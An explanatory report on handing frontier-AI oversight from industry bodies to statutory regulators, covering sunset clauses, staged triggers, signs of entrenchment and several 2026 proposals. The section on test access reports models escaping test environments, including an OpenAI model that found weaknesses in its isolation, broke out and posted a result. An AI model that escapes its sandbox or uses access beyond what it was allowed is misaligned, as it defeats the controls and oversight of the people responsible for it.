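# Handing AI Oversight from Industry to Statutory Regulators: Interim Bodies, Sunset Clauses and Staged Transfers

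## What it means to hand AI oversight from industry to a regulator

The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also do most of the oversight. They choose which dangers to test for, run the tests or pay someone else to, and decide whether the results are good enough for a release. Many governments have accepted this for now and have said that public authorities will take over later, sometimes on a fixed date and sometimes with no date. One reason for waiting is that legislation is slow and the models change every few months. Another is that many of the people who know how to test them work for the companies. The worry about waiting is that public authorities will never take over.

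Interim industry oversight consists of rules, tests or audits that companies or their joint body administer on the understanding that a public authority will later take over or confirm them. In the handover, authority to write rules, inspect or punish passes from the industry body to a statutory regulator, which is a public authority created or empowered by statute. Because the regulator's powers come from legislation, companies cannot opt out. One American example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the agency's staff run cars with crash test dummies into walls, analyze the data, share it with the public and prescribe national standards.

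A middle form is the self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that an industry pays for and that writes and enforces rules for its members. Often a government agency supervises the SRO, approves its rules, and can overrule or punish it. The example that AI companies have in mind is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, discuss a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI body on that model. An independent verification organization has a narrower job. It is a private body with a government license to check whether an AI developer meets safety requirements that others write.

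### Four powers that can move separately

People talk about oversight as one thing that a government either has or lacks. It breaks into four powers, and a government can hold any of them without the others:

- Writing standards: deciding which capabilities count as dangerous and what a company must do when it finds one.
- Testing and inspecting: examining the models, the company's records and its computers, which takes skilled staff and a right of access.
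- Punishing: fining a company, suing it, expelling it from an industry body or taking away its license.
- Stopping a release: keeping a model off the market, or pulling it back, before anyone has proved harm.

In June 2026 the US government used its power to stop a release, though it held very little of the other three powers. Citing national security, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). About two weeks later the government allowed some American companies to have Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called this improvised regulation and counted a second case the same summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House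 did not finalize a framework for testing frontier models until August, after it had imposed the export controls. The framework was voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

Testing has also moved by itself, but only partly. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's mixed results. The center's staff can test a model but cannot fine its maker. Outside evaluators have no right of access, and Nguyen and colleagues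 write that companies grant it at their discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time.

There can be good reasons to move one kind of test before the others. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists federal resources that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A test of whether a model could help someone build such a weapon might therefore belong with a public authority from the start, even if companies keep running the other tests.

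The powers also depend on each other. A regulator that can fine companies but has to rely on the industry body's test results can punish only what the industry's testers report. A regulator with inspectors but no standard may find something alarming and have no rule to apply. Nguyen and colleagues would divide standards and testing further, according to who pays. They would have only money from outside the industry fund the specifications of what "safe" and "tested" mean, AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public run the evaluations. They have in mind the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

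### Three devices for ending an interim arrangement

Suppose that in some country the five largest AI developers set up a Model Testing Council. They pay for it, and each promises not to release a model until the Council has tested how well that model can break into computer systems. Parliament would like a public body, the AI Safety Authority, to do this in the end, but the Authority has eleven employees and no computers able to run the tests. (The country, the Council and the Authority are all invented.)

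A sunset clause ends a law, power or body on a set date unless someone renews it. Parliament could pass a law that makes a Council certificate sufficient for a release, with a sunset clause that ends this recognition on 31 December 2029. The effect depends largely on the fallback rule, which applies if a deadline passes and nobody acts. If the law says that only the Authority can certify models from 1 January 2030, companies have a reason to want the Authority ready in time, because they cannot release anything without it. If the law has no fallback rule, there is no legal test from that date. Most members of parliament will probably think this worse than relying on the Council, and so renew its recognition. A sunset clause can also return oversight to the Council, if Parliament attaches it to the Authority's powers and they lapse in 2029.

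A provisional standards body sets technical standards until a permanent authority or an official standard replaces them. Parliament might adopt the Council's hacking test as the national standard until the Authority publishes its own. The argument for starting with provisional standards is that nobody yet knows how to measure these systems well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that benchmarks saturate (the models all reach top scores, so the test no longer separates them), that evaluators do not report the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate becomes outdated when the model changes. They want an early standards body to acknowledge that confidence in its evaluations is only provisional, and its charter to require it to keep revising its methods.

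The weakness of a provisional standard is that it lasts until someone writes a replacement, and in the example no deadline requires the Authority to do so. By the time it does, the companies will have built their procedures around the Council's test, and copying that test will be the easiest option. The Authority would then have the formal power to write standards, but the Council would have written the whole standard.

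A staged handover transfers oversight in steps, for example, disclosure first, then audits, then binding standards and penalties. Each step needs a trigger, meaning the date, event or finding that starts it.

| Trigger | What the Authority gains | Fallback rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A date: 1 January 2027 | Companies must send it every Council test report | Companies publish the reports themselves |
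| An event: a released model breaks into a bank, hospital or utility | Its inspectors carry out their own audits | Licensed independent verification organizations carry out the audits |
| A finding: a panel of scientists judges the Authority's tests as reliable as the Council's | It writes binding standards, fines companies and can block a release | None |

A fixed date leaves little room for dispute, but it may arrive while the Authority still has eleven employees. An event trigger delays the transfer until something goes wrong. A finding lets the transfer wait until the Authority is ready, so it gives considerable power to whoever makes the finding or can keep the panel from meeting. Since the last row has no fallback rule, the Council could keep writing the standards indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should. Parliament could prevent this by combining devices, for example by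 adding the sunset clause on the Council's certificates.

Under Hassabis's proposal, as Nguyen and colleagues summarize it, companies would at first voluntarily submit models for review up to thirty days before release. Review would become a condition of US deployment once the process was found to have proven itself. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 has no trigger for a shift to mandatory rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found in it only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations".

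### Three outcomes

The public authority may replace the industry body. In the example, the Council closes or shrinks to a trade association, and the Authority takes all four powers. Legislators may instead write the industry body into law and put it under a supervising agency, as with FINRA. The Council then keeps its staff and its test, but its rules need the Authority's approval, and the Authority can overrule or punish it. Or the industry body may stay as it was, with the companies in charge and nobody supervising them.

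Official names do not reliably show which of these has happened. If the Authority hires the Council's whole staff and adopts its rulebook, the Council has been replaced in law, though companies may notice little difference. If Parliament names the Authority as supervisor but gives it no money, the Council looks absorbed but works as before. The outcome can also differ for each power. A public authority might take over penalties completely, supervise the industry body's standards, and leave testing unchanged.

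### Four signs of entrenchment

An arrangement is entrenched when it was meant to be temporary but has become hard to remove. Outsiders can see four signs of entrenchment without guessing at motives.

1. The promised date or trigger passes without a transfer. A lawful postponement counts, because the industry body still has its powers the next morning.
2. The industry body keeps the final say on rules. The thing to look for is whether any public official can reject or rewrite a rule that the body wants, and whether one ever has.
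3. The public authority lacks the staff, access or money to do the work itself. Closing the industry body would then mean that the work stops.
4. The law comes to require or presume the industry body. A statute may name it, or a company may be able to meet a legal duty only by holding its certificate. Removing the body then takes new legislation as well as a decision.

CAISI is an example of a body that lacks staff, access or money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and in November the head of its parent institute was still filling in. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed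 a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics fear the White House will soften the unit's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. Either way, CAISI in its current state could not take over the companies' testing next month if Congress told it to.

One sign alone proves little, because deadlines slip for ordinary reasons and new regulators are nearly always short of staff. But one sign tends to lead to another. An authority with no laboratory will ask for a later deadline, and each extension gives legislators another opportunity to write the industry body into law.

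Keeping an industry body permanently is not in itself a failure. Some people hold that a supervised industry body is the better end state, because the industry pays for it and supplies the expertise while a public agency keeps the power to overrule it. A legislature that deliberately chooses this arrangement can change its mind later. That is different from promising a handover, letting the date pass and finding ten years later that nobody in government can do the job. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a FINRA-style body for AI may last for years, and they judge it by whether regulators and the public come to trust it. The four signs measure how hard it would be to end the arrangement if people stopped trusting it.

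### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

In the United States, AI companies still do most of the oversight themselves. Six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported no enforcement mechanism. The six have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government has CAISI, the voluntary testing framework, and a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan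 (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Congress has bills before it but has not passed a statute. The binding rules written for frontier AI come mainly from the European Union's AI Act and the laws of a few US states.

Proposals for what should come next fall into three groups. Hassabis and others want a voluntary industry body that later becomes binding. A second group wants supervised self-regulation to be the lasting arrangement. A third, which includes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants a statutory regulator from the start. Axios describes his plan as a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. The groups disagree about whether the government should have the sole final say, and whether binding powers should wait until the tests have proved reliable. They also disagree about whether companies will keep their promises in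 the meantime, whether a working industry body makes legislators less likely to act, and whether a public authority could ever hire enough testers to do without an industry body.

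## The case for a voluntary industry body that later becomes binding

Most people who want to begin with a voluntary industry body accept that binding rules should come later. They favor this order because most of the testers work for the companies, Congress is slow, and the tests are so new that a law naming them would soon be out of date. They want the companies to fund a body now, the body to try its tests on real models, and passing those tests to become compulsory once there is evidence that they work.

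Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) makes the fullest case for an industry body on grounds of speed and expertise. Google writes that frontier AI is "moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy", whereas a private body could pay market-rate salaries, hire people who know the technology and get them security clearances. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, presents this as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation. Hassabis argues from uncertainty in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). He writes that nobody knows for sure what will happen next and that even the experts disagree, so he wants rules that a technical body can revise every few months and tighten if the danger grows.

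There is also a political argument for starting with a voluntary body. The Trump administration had repeatedly said it did not want to license AI, and Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, thought Trump might approve of a body that was somewhat removed from government, voluntary at first and cost taxpayers nothing. This argument depends on what one administration would accept, and it may not hold under the next.

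The claim about expertise is true today, as CAISI's small budget and unfilled directorship suggest. How long it stays true depends partly on who hires the testers. An industry body that pays market-rate salaries would recruit the people a public authority would need to take over. Each year of this would make it harder for the authority to do the work itself, which is one sign of entrenchment.

### Hassabis's Standards Body

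Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a Standards Body similar to FINRA. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding, because it would need enough money to attract the best researchers and run large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Hassabis went a little further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

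The body would first decide whom its rules cover by choosing benchmarks and setting a threshold on each. A model above the thresholds would count as "frontier-class" whatever its country of origin. Models below them would be exempt, which would spare most startups and universities. The body would encourage the makers of frontier models to publish technical details, secure their own computers, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

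Companies would share each frontier model up to thirty days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get around its own safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with anything related to national security. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the companies when writing them, but in time it should write "held-out" tests, which the companies never see and so cannot train their models to pass.

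Hassabis's phrase "up to" sets a maximum testing period, so a company that hands over a model on Tuesday and releases it on Thursday has complied with the scheme. Kahn gives the period as at least thirty days, which would guarantee the testers a month.

Hassabis covers the move from voluntary to mandatory in one sentence. He writes that formalization "could quickly follow" once "the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust", and a model would then have to pass before its maker could deploy it in the US market. He does not say who would judge the protocol or how, and he gives no date. He is more specific about emergencies, in which the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies.

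Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, objected to this within a week. Kahn reports that he saw the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary body but insisted on "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Others asked for less. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful, and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar and generally opposes anything like a license, said it was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. The plan probably has such wide support partly because it is vague enough to appeal both to people who want mandatory testing in a year and to people who hope it never comes.

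### Google's FARO

Google's white paper, dated 25 June 2026, came out three weeks before the essay and gives more detail about how such a body would work. Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which would write and enforce rules for its members while a supervising agency kept a veto. The agency could be the Commerce Department, the Treasury or the Department of Energy. Google's precedents include FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which works under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not say which group should have the majority.

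A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google suggests initially defining this as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough threshold that some existing rules use. Google thinks this is a poor measure of danger, so it wants the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent institute, to promptly replace it with a test of what the model can do, such as whether it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

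Audits would come in two stages. In the first, each company would publish a safety framework describing which risks it watches for, how it responds to them, how it secures unreleased models and how it plans for serious incidents. Once a year, an auditor hired by the company would check whether it had followed the framework, which Google calls a procedural audit. The company would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework before releasing any materially new model. In the second stage, a substantive audit, independent auditors would check the models against common standards. Google writes that companies "could be required" to submit to these audits once the FARO has adopted and validated the standards.

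A procedural audit can show that a company did what it promised, but not that the promise was enough, so a company with a lax framework would pass more easily than one with a strict framework. Google would also have auditors work from a standard set of documents, let the company fix problems before the report is final, and send the final report confidentially to the FARO. Google sensibly wants to protect intellectual property and keep security weaknesses out of the wrong hands, but legislators and outside scientists would then have little evidence of their own on whether the second stage was due. Unlike Hassabis's plan, Google's does at least identify who would decide this, but it is the FARO, which would be validating its own standards.

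### From the June order to the December deadlines

The government had already begun its own voluntary scheme. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had postponed a similar order in May, and by June the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

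The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security sixty days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to thirty days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The government can therefore see a model well before the public does. The benchmarks cover only hacking, and the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. To make these reviews compulsory, the government would need authority from elsewhere, most likely a statute.

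In the same month, the administration imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, Axios reported. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, and released it to the public in July after testing with the Commerce Department. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". The crackdown is probably the companies' best argument for a standing body, because it showed that the government would step in even without one, and companies could at least plan around a body with written procedures.

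On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body. According to Kahn's account of the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, Trump's chief of staff was reviewing it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would supervise the new body. The proposal was close to what Hassabis and Google had asked for.

On 4 August the White House went over its voluntary testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would learn the details. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*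 (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cited a report from The Information that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to the same report, the companies then decided to go ahead without the government.

The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had not decided, or at least had not disclosed, how the body would enforce them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs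 guardrails but objected to those developers writing them. A supervising agency with a veto would have partly answered his objection, but the new plan does not include one.

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments, which had no dates at first. The companies agreed on dates with the government's task force in early December, and Stan lists them all.

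| Commitment in the accord | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | In place by 31 December 2026 | Whether anyone outside the company hears of failures |
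| An external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the audit ends, and which standard the auditor applies |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee does not meet |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common standards. Apart from the missing penalties, the largest gap is that the internal team and the external auditor both report to a committee of the company's own board. A public authority that wanted to take over in 2028 would have no right under the accord to see their findings.

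The accord's supporters disagree on whether it is temporary. Its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seem to regard it as interim. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reported, and Zuckerberg said much the same. Sacks, however, treated the work as finished. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus on a bill "elusive". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation, which is different from a statute.

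The December dates are still an improvement on September, and they came out of a meeting with officials, so government pressure can evidently advance a voluntary scheme without a statute. But all five are start dates, and none ends the voluntary stage. Over six months the companies went ahead with the voluntary half of Hassabis's and Google's idea, while the binding half shrank from a federal veto and compulsory tests to a remark that legislation may make sense one day.

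### Who pays, and who gets access

Nguyen and colleagues published their critique in July, when a body under the SEC still looked likely. They thought such a body could be a reasonable answer, but that public trust in it would depend on its design. Hassabis and Google had written earlier, so their replies to the critique have to be inferred from the designs they proposed.

Nguyen and colleagues fear that the body will come to serve the companies that fund it, as the credit-rating agencies did. Hassabis answers that good testers and computing power are expensive and that most of the board would be independent. Google would add the agency's veto as a further safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues do not think an independent majority is enough. FINRA already requires its public governors to outnumber the industry's, yet there are still worries about what Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift",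 in which the public members' own interests change over time and the board's attention moves away from the public.

FINRA's critics have an example of this. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but, Kahn reports, did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities litigation, counted at least thirteen brokerages that deserved the label. Its work may incline it to find problems, but even allowing for that, zero is low. Hassabis is right that the body needs a lot of money, but that does not settle who should control it. Congress could set a compulsory fee that raises the same sum without letting a company threaten to stop paying.

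Access is the more serious problem, because companies in a voluntary scheme would still decide what outside evaluators may see. Hassabis replies that access would become compulsory later, and that until then companies would want the prestige of having a model that qualifies as frontier-class. Prestige may well attract a company that is proud of its new model, but it is less likely to attract one that is behind schedule and suspects the tests will go badly.

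A review just before release can also come too late. The incidents that led up to the accord mostly happened while companies were still testing their models. Mascellino reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and similar disclosures by Meta and OpenAI. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had instructions to post a result on GitHub, a code-sharing website, although OpenAI had cut it off from the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in its isolated environment, broke out and posted the result. A tester who receives a model thirty days before release would learn of such an incident afterwards, if at all.

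Nguyen and colleagues would have companies sign multiyear agreements that tie their funding to access, including to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. Neither Hassabis nor Google goes that far. Google's auditors would see mostly documents. The accord does better here than the earlier plans because its controls apply during training, though the people checking them work for the company or under contract to it.

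### When do the tests count as proven?

On measurement, Nguyen and colleagues object that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that no institution, public or private, has done it at scale. Supporters of a voluntary start largely agree, which is why they would not make the tests binding yet. Hassabis would keep revising the tests, and Google would begin with procedures. Nguyen and colleagues would also begin by certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of single models. So there is wide agreement that today's tests should not be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

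Supporters of a voluntary body are right that tests should be shown to work before they become binding, but this is a reason to make submission compulsory early. A company can be required to submit its model for testing long before the model is required to pass. Voluntary submission makes it harder to find out whether the tests work. If the companies with the most worrying models stay away, the body will build up a record of safe models passing, and nobody will learn whether its tests can catch a dangerous one.

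Someone then has to decide whether the tests are good enough. A panel of scientists seems better than the alternatives, provided that it publishes its reasons. The companies would face costs and delays if they said yes, and the industry body, which would decide under Google's plan, would be judging its own work. The SEC knows much less about biological weapons than about brokers, and Congress's slowness was the reason for starting without it. The director of the NSA already decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409, so one official could make a technical decision of this kind. But the NSA's benchmarks are classified, and a company that loses a release will not accept a finding that no outsider can check. To explain its decisions without publishing instructions for an attack, the panel could follow Nguyen and colleagues, who propose public ratings, confidential findings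 for the company, and classified details for people with clearance.

It is also difficult to measure whether the tests are "effective" and "robust". Presumably "effective" means that they catch dangerous models and let harmless ones through, and "robust" means that a second team gets the same result and that a company cannot train a model to pass. Real disasters are too rare to check the tests against, but a national laboratory could mix models with hidden dangerous abilities among ordinary ones and have the testers look for them. Because Hassabis would replace tests every quarter, a verdict on one set would be out of date within months, so the panel should judge how well the body keeps finding such models over a year or so.

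Hassabis's own forecast suggests making the tests binding by January 2028. He told Axios in July 2026 that within eighteen months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have the hacking abilities that worried people then and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. If the tests are still voluntary by that date, they will have missed much of the danger he wants them to catch.

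A usable trigger might read as follows. The dates and numbers are placeholders that a legislature would have to argue over.

> 1. From 1 March 2027, a company must give the Standards Body at least thirty days' access to a frontier model before releasing it in the United States, and access on request to models it uses only internally.
> 2. By 31 December 2027, a panel of seven scientists must publish a finding on whether the Body's tests are reliable. The supervising agency appoints the panel. No member may have worked for a frontier company, or held its shares, in the past three years.
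> 3. The tests are reliable if the Body has found at least nine in ten of the dangerous abilities that a national laboratory hid in test models, has wrongly failed no more than one harmless model in ten, and has reached the same verdict as a second team on at least nine models in ten.
> 4. If the panel finds the tests reliable, from 1 April 2028 a company's model must pass them before any release.
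> 5. If the panel finds them unreliable, it must explain why and judge them again within six months. After a second failure, a public authority takes over the writing of the tests.
> 6. If the panel publishes no finding by the deadline, clause 4 applies as if the panel had found the tests reliable.

Clause 6, the fallback rule, would probably provoke the most argument. Weak tests could become binding because a panel was late, and some harmless models might wait for months as a result. But if the voluntary stage continued whenever the panel failed to report, every company that disliked the tests would gain from delay, and so would an administration that never appointed the panel. Under clause 6, anyone who thinks the tests are not ready has a reason to make sure the panel meets. Clause 5 stops the Body from keeping its role indefinitely if it keeps failing.

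Congress would have to pass these clauses early, which removes some of the appeal of starting without Congress. But it could leave the content of the tests to the Body and decide only who judges them, how and by when, so it would have less to settle than if it wrote the tests itself. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could write a similar panel, measure and date into the charter of their Standards Authority. They could do this without a statute, but they could then also vote to change the date.

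## The case for supervised self-regulation as the lasting arrangement

Some people would keep the industry body permanently instead of handing its role to a regulator. They would require every frontier company to join and give a government agency the power to overrule the body. Mark Thomas, a recent graduate of Harvard Law School, has developed this idea in the most detail.

Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that spends more time testing releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. He points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee because its competitors were "blazing ahead", and to OpenAI, which cut the time it spends on testing before a release. If every company had to follow the same rules, none would lose by following them. This is a good argument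 for compulsory rules, but a statutory regulator could also write them.

Like Google, Thomas (2026) argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the regulator should be private partly because a private body could pay more and move faster. A good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress will let a civil servant earn. Thomas adds that the president could not fire the board of a private nonprofit. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire the heads of independent agencies at will, so any public AI regulator would follow the politics of whoever was in office.

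This last reason is the strongest one for making the industry body permanent. An agency might one day find enough testers, but it would still answer to a president who could fire its head. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an agency industry funding, higher pay and quicker procedures, but says it never has. That is a little too strong, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already charges the banks it supervises and sets its own pay scale, though its salaries don't reach $1 million.

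### How Thomas's body would work

Membership would be compulsory for anyone who maintains a model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold Google also suggests as a start. Only the supervising agency could change the threshold. Thomas insists on this because the threshold determines who pays to comply and who votes on the rules, and existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote. Models that anyone can download are harder to cover because their makers have little reason to cooperate. The agency would keep a register of those that had passed publicly funded tests, and an American business that wanted to offer one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards.

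In April Thomas proposed giving each company its own seat on the board. By July he wanted the companies to elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no single company could push for rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has twelve public governors and ten from the industry. The independents would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Appointing a new one would require majorities of both the sitting independents and the industry governors. Thomas wants governors the companies respect, but this rule would also let half of the industry governors block anyone they expect to be strict.

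The body's technical staff would draft the rules, and both its board and the agency would have to approve them. Thomas expects that, left alone, the body would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He therefore gives the agency two powers that existing regulators hold. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard on a particular subject, and the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. If the agency asked in March for a rule on models that copy themselves onto other computers, and the body had produced nothing adequate by a September deadline, the agency could impose its own rule. Neither Hassabis nor the White House accord provides a usable fallback of this kind.

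An AI body could make small changes, such as replacing an outdated benchmark, faster than large ones. In his April essay, Thomas borrowed FINRA's procedure, under which a minor rule change takes effect on publication and the SEC has sixty days to reverse it.

Examiners who do not design the tests would audit how a company chooses training data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass the tests, which goes well beyond the thirty days before release in Hassabis's plan. If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. A formal decision could be appealed to the board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the agency would impose large fines and suspend models already on the market. The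 agency could also bring its own cases, so the body could not protect a member by doing nothing.

To pay for all this, Thomas first proposed charging AI companies fees, but in July he replaced the fees with a levy on companies that sell computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses their computing power, including people running foreign models on American machines. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate. Because the levy is compulsory, it answers Nguyen and colleagues' worry about funding better than Hassabis's independent majority does. It would still take some money directly from a developer, since Google both builds frontier models and sells computing power.

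The levy would pay for the private body, however, and Thomas provides no similar income for the agency above it, which he would build around CAISI's testing staff. CAISI's whole budget of $10 million would pay for ten engineers at his benchmark salary, and they would have to check the work of a body with a guaranteed share of the country's spending on computing. The SEC does supervise FINRA, whose budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as its own, but the SEC has far more than ten people. Unless Congress also funds the agency, it will approve what the body sends because it will not have the staff to check it.

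### Starting before there is a statute

Compulsory membership needs new legislation, but Thomas would begin with a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and protect them from antitrust claims over what they do to carry it out. The AI companies would form an early version of the body, write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that did not follow the guidelines.

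Unlike the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning on their own, this scheme would at least let a public official say no. It would also have a sunset clause, because the act limits such agreements to five years unless officials renew them. But Thomas recommends the scheme to companies partly because those that join early would have an advantage in "setting norms likely to persist through formal recognition". The norms probably would persist, since legislators can easily copy a provisional test into law, and federal contracts would already refer to this one. A company that joined in 2027 could shape the binding rules of 2030 before Congress had voted on any of them. Thomas finds this acceptable because he wants the body to last, but it would begin to entrench a body that others regard as interim.

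Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, also expects self-regulation to come first, but more because of the courts than because of the technology. Judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and companies have new ways to fight agencies' rules and penalties. Congress is also slow and divided. Gavoor therefore thinks industry bodies will be a main source of American AI governance in the near term. These range from groups that write voluntary codes to organizations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and real sanctions. Government would support them through its purchasing, and Congress could later write them into law, especially to override conflicting state laws.

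City Journal quotes Gavoor as writing that companies participate in self-regulation "in part to stave off federal or state intervention", and that the threat of outside regulation shrinks as self-regulation becomes effective. If so, the later law is least likely to pass when the industry body is working well, and if it does pass, it may mainly protect the body from the states.

### Several private regulators instead of one

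A single body is hard to dismiss because nobody else can do its job. *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes avoiding this by having several private regulators compete. They argue that governments cannot turn laws into technical requirements fast enough, and that industry should not be left to settle questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear in return for a useful product. So the government would set the outcome and private regulators would work out how to achieve it. The government would license and audit these regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. Companies could switch to a cheaper or more convenient regulator, but in theory not to a laxer one, because a regulator that missed the outcome would lose its license.

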